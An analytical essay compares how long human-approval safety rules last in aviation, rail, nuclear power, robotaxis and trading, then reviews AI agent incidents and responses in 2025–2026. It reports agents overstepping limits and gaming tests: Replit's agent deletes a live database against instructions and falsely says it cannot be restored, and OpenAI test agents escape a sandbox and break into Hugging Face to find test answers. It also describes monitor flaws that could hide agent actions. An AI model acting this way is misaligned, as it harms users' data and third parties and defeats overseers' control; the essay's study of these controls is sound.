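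The train rule fits neither theory well. It took effect long after public alarm about Lac-Mégantic had passed, and it survived an administration committed to removing rules. Coffee's reasoning about organised groups still helps explain it, because the railways faced unions that were just as permanent and had as much to lose. Downs's point about agencies fits the reactor engineer, whose post depended on the NRC and its inspectors rather than on public memory of the 1979 accident.

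Coffee's curve should have applied to the trading limits, which constrain the kind of industry Coffee had in mind. They lasted anyway, probably because they stop few legitimate trades and the firms want them too. Knight's share of its loss, as the break-even rule defines it, was close to 100 per cent, and it needed outside investors to rescue it within days. A broker that bears so much of the loss has little reason to lobby against a cheap check.

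### What the lasting rules had in common

The costs below are the illustrative ones from above, plus a conductor who costs $50 an hour on a ten-hour freight run.

| Rule | Cost per operation | Organised group that gains | Cheaper automatic substitute | Later accidents | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person in the cockpit (EU) | $7 a flight | None; pilots objected | No | Yes | Recommended again, not binding |
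| Two-person train crew (US) | $500 a train | Rail unions | Partial | Yes | Binding, with exceptions |
| Engineer on each reactor shift (US) | 15 cents per megawatt-hour | Weak | No | None as serious in the US | Binding, but one person can hold two roles |
| Safety driver in a robotaxi (California) | $15 a ride | Weak | Yes | Yes | Not required with a driverless permit |
| Automatic limits on trading (US) | Far below one cent an order | Brokers and investors | Already automatic | Yes | Binding |

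The cockpit rule was among the cheapest and lapsed first, while the train rule costs far more and has lasted, so low cost alone was not enough to keep a rule in place. Cost matters more as a share of what the operation earns than as a dollar amount. Fifteen dollars is most of a taxi fare, whereas $500 is a small part of what a railway earns from a hundred-wagon train.

All five industries had a permanent regulator, so having one can't explain why some rules lasted. The rules differed in whether the regulator had made them binding and whether anyone checked compliance. EASA's bulletin was advice, which an airline could drop with a memo. To drop the train rule, a US administration now has to follow a public procedure and give reasons a court will accept. In 2021 a court rejected the regulator's reasons.

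Pilots and train crews are both well-organised and have safety expertise, but train crews supported their rule and pilots opposed theirs. The train rule secures a colleague's job, while the cockpit rule created no jobs and had someone watch the pilot. People will defend a rule that protects their work long after an accident, but they may stop supporting one that makes their work more annoying, even if it is supposed to help them. Approval prompts are mostly of the second kind, as the programmers who switch them off have shown. That could change if companies employed many people specifically to review agents.

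Rules requiring a human seem most at risk when a cheap automatic substitute exists. Such substitutes removed the safety driver and kept human approval out of stock trading. American trains have only a partial substitute, an automatic system that prevents collisions and speeding. The regulator listed eight of a conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform. If technology takes over those functions too, the rule will allow a railway to apply for one-person crews by showing that they are as safe, even if memories of past accidents have not faded.

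A later accident strengthens a requirement for a human only if people believe a human would have prevented it. The Lufthansa incident revived the cockpit rule because a second person would clearly have helped. Knight's loss strengthened the case for automatic controls because the firm's staff had ignored the emails. The Cruise crash led to action against Cruise, but not to an industry-wide return of safety drivers.

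### How far five cases go, and how agents differ

These five well-known cases can't establish what makes rules last, and they are better evidence of how rules survive or fail than of how often they do. People still write about all five, so the sample leaves out rules that disappeared quietly and rules so settled that nobody discusses them. Four of the five involved a human requirement, which is still binding in some form for trains and reactors. The train rule is only two and a half years old and could still be removed. Even if the four were a random sample, two surviving out of four would be compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. The conditions in the table also overlap, so no case isolates the effect of any one condition.

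AI agents are far more numerous than trains or reactors. The NRC oversees fewer than a hundred power reactors and keeps resident inspectors at the sites, but nobody could do the same for millions of agent sessions on private computers. An aircraft accident leads to an independent investigation and a public report, and EASA relied on four of those when it restored its recommendation. A company whose agent deletes its own data may tell no one, so regulators could miss the repeated accidents that would justify a rule.

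Agents act at a speed somewhere between that of trains and trading programs. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take one action a minute. If a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each prompt, approving every action would take 250 reviewers working at once. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible. If only those needed approval, there would be eight prompts a minute, which two reviewers could handle. The cost of the broader rule would resemble that of having a person approve every share order, while the cost of the narrower one would resemble that of keeping an engineer on a reactor shift.

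Agents' work is also much easier to move. A railway can't take its tracks to another country, and Uber needed a truck to move its cars out of California, but a company can send a task in seconds to an agent run by a foreign contractor, or download a model and run it with no approval step. A strict rule in one country might therefore push the riskiest work to places with weaker rules. That would reduce the rule's benefit at home and give companies a good argument for repealing it.

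The Market Access Rule suggests a partial answer. It puts the duty on the brokers that every order must go through to reach an American exchange, rather than on trading programs wherever they run. Many of the irreversible actions an agent can take similarly go through banks, email providers and cloud companies. A law could require these companies to hold a large transfer or a mass deletion until a person confirms it. This would not protect files on a private laptop, and the person confirming could be as inattentive as any other reviewer. But regulators would have far fewer organisations to inspect, and moving the agent abroad would not avoid the check.

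## What happened to agents' autonomy after the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Agents have now caused enough serious incidents for a direct test of whether accidents lead to lasting limits on what agents may do alone. The evidence so far comes from companies' own rules, because no legislature appears to have required human approval for agents in response.

### Replit and Amazon

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from a customer's description. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying it out and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 company executives. It also wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

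Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes. The main one gave each project separate databases for development and live use, so that an agent working on the code could no longer damage the live data. Replit also made backups easier to restore and added a mode in which the agent only discusses and plans. None of these changes required a person to approve the agent's actions. The separate databases became a standard part of the product. But in September 2025, two months after the accident, Replit launched a new version of the agent, which it advertised as able to work alone for up to 200 minutes.

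The accident therefore led to a lasting limit on what the agent could access, while the time it could work without a person increased. That is a reasonable response to this failure, because separating the databases protects the data even if the agent ignores its instructions. Lemkin's instruction was only a sentence in a conversation, like the one that failed to stop OpenClaw from deleting Summer Yue's emails.

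In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them. CNBC reported that an internal memo described the extra checks as temporary, to be followed by more durable safeguards, some of them automated. Amazon doesn't publish its internal review rules, so it is unclear how widely the requirement applied or whether it is still in force.

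A rule like this is hard to sustain if agents keep producing more. Suppose a senior engineer approves the work of four juniors, who each submit five changes a day. At 15 minutes per review, that takes five hours a day. If the juniors' output doubles, reviewing takes ten hours, and the senior engineer has to delay releases, find help or read less, though the company could still keep the rule on paper.

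### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment and got onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI's documents and later news reports show what the company stopped and what has resumed.

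| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The test involved, and outside network access for the affected research environment | Other work resumed case by case |
| 23–29 July | All work with the family of research models mainly responsible | OpenAI moved the models to restricted storage |
| Late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks |
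| 7 August | Internal work with Astra, an upcoming model, that fell short of new security requirements | Resumed in stages; OpenAI has since released Astra models |
| By 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| By 25 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed by 1 October, without internet access for training |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for completing them. The model can often use tools and run code during this stage, so the training carries some of the same risks as using an agent.

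The Astra restrictions had a separate cause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, so its safety policy required it to slow development until it had adequate safeguards. The policy existed before the break-in, so this limit didn't depend on public alarm.

All these limits applied to OpenAI's own research. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and nothing in the company's response made customers' agents ask for approval more often. OpenAI justifies the difference by saying that the agents in the test ran without the safeguards it gives customers. In a test it built afterwards, the production version of ChatGPT's instructions and software reduced a model's tendency to break into infrastructure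 more than a hundredfold. The effect is large, but OpenAI designed that later test itself, with the incident in mind.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work had brought great cost and delays to research, but it gave no figure. The pause also came when investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue, according to 刘 (2026) in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 per cent from the previous quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the next models were still due soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

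That pressure gave the company good reason to keep the pause short, so pausing at all is some evidence that it took the risk seriously. Some readers suspected instead that "safety" was a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. 刘 notes that an outsider can hardly tell which explanation is true.

### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent under test got around its network restrictions again. It was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet, and it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such case OpenAI had reported since it announced new security measures on 18 August, 33 days earlier.

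The harm seems to have been slight, but OpenAI stopped more than it had in July. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, said the company would not resume any use of the most capable models until it had strengthened its systems further. OpenAI also decided not to resume training until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had run its own attacks on the system to look for others.

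OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but did not announce this until 23 October. It had made teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI also resumed internal use of its most advanced models.

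The two training pauses together lasted at most about 25 days. That is close to the month of progress an AI developer might lose each year to approval prompts, according to the earlier rough estimate. The pauses covered only some of the company's work, so they probably delayed it less than a full stop of the same length would have. They were also temporary, while the loss from prompts would recur every year. This helps explain why a company might accept a pause after an accident but not a permanent approval rule.

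OpenAI itself decided when it had met its conditions. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

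### Approval, containment or monitoring

After July, OpenAI planned stronger isolation, automated monitoring, training models to behave better, and clearer rules for responding to alarms, rather than requiring a person to approve what its agents do. After September, it added a ban on internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments built for this purpose. The ban is an example of narrow permissions, and it rules out any training task that needs the live internet.

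The new system still relies on people to respond to alerts from AI monitors, which read the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building software to end a test automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

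Unlike an approval prompt, this lets the agents keep working while people decide. If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, the 1,000 agents in the earlier example, each taking one action a minute, would take 60,000 more actions before anyone paused them. Under an approval rule they would take none, but the company would need the 250 reviewers.

The break-in was on a similar scale. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. One person would have needed about 71 hours to look at each event for 15 seconds, though not every event was necessarily an action that would have needed approval.

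An hour's delay would probably have been short enough in July. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says that its automated reviewer for customers, when run on records of the incident, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. The results therefore show that the monitors can detect a repeat of July, but are weaker evidence that they would detect a new kind of attack.

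The case for relying on people was weak because they had already missed several chances to stop these agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff linked the activity to the test but advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They made repairs. The company restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by the next day.

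None of these people was clicking through hundreds of prompts, so approval fatigue can't explain what happened. They had evidence of a problem but no clear rule for when it was serious enough to stop the work. The new 30-minute rule addresses this for the most severe alerts by stopping work unless someone can show that it is safe. An approval prompt has the same advantage, since the agent does nothing until a person agrees.

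OpenAI estimates that the monitors also use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models they watch. With a fixed supply of computers, every 100 units of agents' work would need another 20 for monitoring, so the company would get about 17 per cent less work done. That is near the top of the earlier range for approval prompts, 5 to 20 per cent of pull requests, though the two figures measure different things and the computing power needed for monitoring varies a lot between tasks. Still, automated oversight is more expensive than the comparison with a reviewer's wage can make it seem. Its advantage is that it works at night and doesn't make the agent wait.

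OpenAI has already loosened one of its controls. The day before it disclosed its part in the break-in, the company described a separate case in which it had paused an unreleased model that left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. IT Brief UK describes what seems to be the same model after its return to limited internal use. OpenAI said the first version of the new controls was deliberately conservative, and that it had since adjusted them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. It reported no serious attempts to get around them since the model's return.

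This change may be sensible tuning, because fewer false alarms leave people with more attention for real ones, or it may be an early sign that the limits are eroding. An outsider would need the catch rate before and after the change to tell which. Anthropic published that kind of comparison when it described the two stages of its automated reviewer.

By November, human approval was no more prominent than before. The summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as the company's ways of managing risk.

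### What employers said they would do

Surveys suggest that some companies using agents became more cautious over the summer. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys in which the technology news site VentureBeat asked organisations whether they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year. Among those using autonomous agents, the share answering yes fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

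The August survey had 140 respondents, and 16 per cent of them worked for organisations without autonomous agents. That leaves about 118, so the 42 per cent is roughly 49 people. For a random sample of 118, the 56 per cent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose to take part, so the samples weren't random, and different people answered each month.

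A larger share of August's respondents also had the final say over buying AI, 53 per cent compared with 44 per cent in July. This doesn't seem to explain the fall, because the share answering yes within that group fell even more, from 88 to 61 per cent. Respondents' attitudes probably did change, but the size of the change is uncertain.

The timing fits a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, but the survey didn't establish a cause. Many respondents also had a more direct reason to distrust automated tests than a break-in at another company. Among those whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61 per cent said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year.

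More respondents expected to keep human approval in August than in July, but the share who thought human review would be the fastest-growing type of spending on reliability barely changed, from 31 to 30 per cent. It was the most common answer in both months. If reviewers' hours grow more slowly than agents' output, the catch rate will probably fall, as it does in the queueing models.

KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on managing AI risk, has reported a larger change. In its surveys, the share of firms that bar agents from making autonomous decisions in high-risk uses rose from 22 to 67 per cent. A change in the question or the mix of respondents may explain part of this rise, so the figures are better evidence of its direction than of its size. A firm can also adopt this ban without slowing most of its agents. For example, a bank might forbid an agent to refuse a loan but still let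 another agent write code overnight.

Automated approval was spreading in the same months. Anthropic made it the default for most Claude Code users in August, the month of the second VentureBeat survey, and OpenAI wrote in its report on the break-in that it recommends its own version to customers. These trends are compatible because VentureBeat asked about the last check before a change reaches a live system, whereas automated approval mostly replaces the many small prompts before that check. The engineer at Nuro combines the two by leaving agents running overnight and reading each code review in the morning.

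If many companies work this way, human review is moving to fewer and more important decisions, roughly in line with the break-even rule. But protection then depends on permissions and automated reviewers while an agent is still working.

### Political responses

Governments and AI companies made several proposals in the second half of 2026, and most would limit something other than agents' autonomy.

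| Proposal or action | What it limits | Effect on agents' autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| US order against two Anthropic models, June | Who can use the models | None |
| Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier, September | The speed of AI development | Indirect |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November | Not yet decided | Unknown |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November | How far AI exceeds human ability | Only if the required safeguards include limits on autonomy |
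| Britain's Manchester Compact, November | To be negotiated, but covers human oversight | Possible |
| SAFE AI Act draft in the US Congress | Dangerous models and the growth of their abilities | Indirect, through liability |

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The order came before the break-in, so it wasn't a response to it. The models were available again on 1 July. Until then, customers could run Anthropic's other models with as much autonomy as before.

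The order shows that a government can use existing powers to remove an AI model from the market within days, and that such a restriction can be short-lived. This restriction may have been easier to lift than an approval rule would be, because the department that imposed it ended it with one decision.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Plumb describes it as a call for slower development and stronger safety oversight, and reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then expressed support for greater caution. Slower development would give researchers more time to study today's agents, but it wouldn't change what those agents may do without human approval. Companies could well use a slowdown to give existing models more freedom, since Anthropic's usage data suggested that models could already handle more autonomy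 than people allowed them.

OpenAI's proposal has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI developers to agree on a series of limits. To pass each one, a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that this misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The measure also can't capture autonomy, because a model gets the same score whether it runs in Manual mode or bypass mode.

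The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. The liability rule would cover a case like the Hugging Face incident, but apparently not one like the Replit incident, where the customer lost his own data.

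Liability would probably lead developers to make their automated reviewers stricter. In the running example, Anthropic's automated reviewer would let through 55 cents of expected loss per action. A developer liable for that loss could gain by spending up to 55 cents per action to prevent it. Human approval would increase only where the software performed badly or a court expected a person's signature.

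Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, which is unlikely for a discussion draft, they would begin in July 2028, two years after the break-in.

Britain's proposal is the most likely to affect autonomy directly. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government's announcement, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Human oversight can mean very different things, as the EU's AI Act shows. If the compact follows that law, it will require that people be able to intervene, which companies could satisfy with monitoring and a stop button. Requiring human approval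 for irreversible actions would be a much bigger change, and nothing announced so far includes that requirement.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026). He left governments to decide what the framework would contain.

None of these proposals seems to require human approval only for irreversible actions, the narrow mandate that would cost least. One reason may be that such a rule looks irrelevant to the July break-in. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access at all, so the obvious failure was in the barrier, and politicians concluded that AI companies needed closer supervision. An accident in which a customer's agent transferred money or destroyed records with full permission would be a better argument for an approval rule.

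### What five months can show

Less than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and early December, but that is long enough to see which limits companies chose first. Replit and OpenAI restricted what agents could access, and OpenAI also added automated monitoring. Amazon reportedly added human approval as a temporary measure. Whereas later incidents brought a second person back to European cockpits, OpenAI kept its approach after a second incident in September and made the barrier stricter.

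The period is too short to show whether these limits will last. Europe's cockpit recommendation lapsed after 16 months. If a limit had an even chance of disappearing within 16 months, with the same risk every month, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of surviving its first five months. Most limits that fragile would therefore still be in place in December, as would durable ones.

The lack of a mandate is equally weak evidence. Canada required two-person train crews within weeks of the Lac-Mégantic disaster, while the United States took almost eleven years. The break-in also put little pressure on governments to act, because nobody died and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers.

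The end of OpenAI's pauses doesn't count as erosion either, because the company presented them as temporary from the start and set conditions for ending the second one. The September incident resulted from a gap in the new controls, and there is no sign that anyone had relaxed them. The adjustment to the earlier model's controls is the only clear case of loosening, and it may have been an improvement.

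OpenAI's ban on internet access during training will be a better test of whether such limits last. Most real jobs require agents to use the live internet, so researchers will have a reason to ask for exceptions for as long as the ban lasts. No outside body enforces it, and the public might not learn that it had ended unless OpenAI announced it or another agent escaped.
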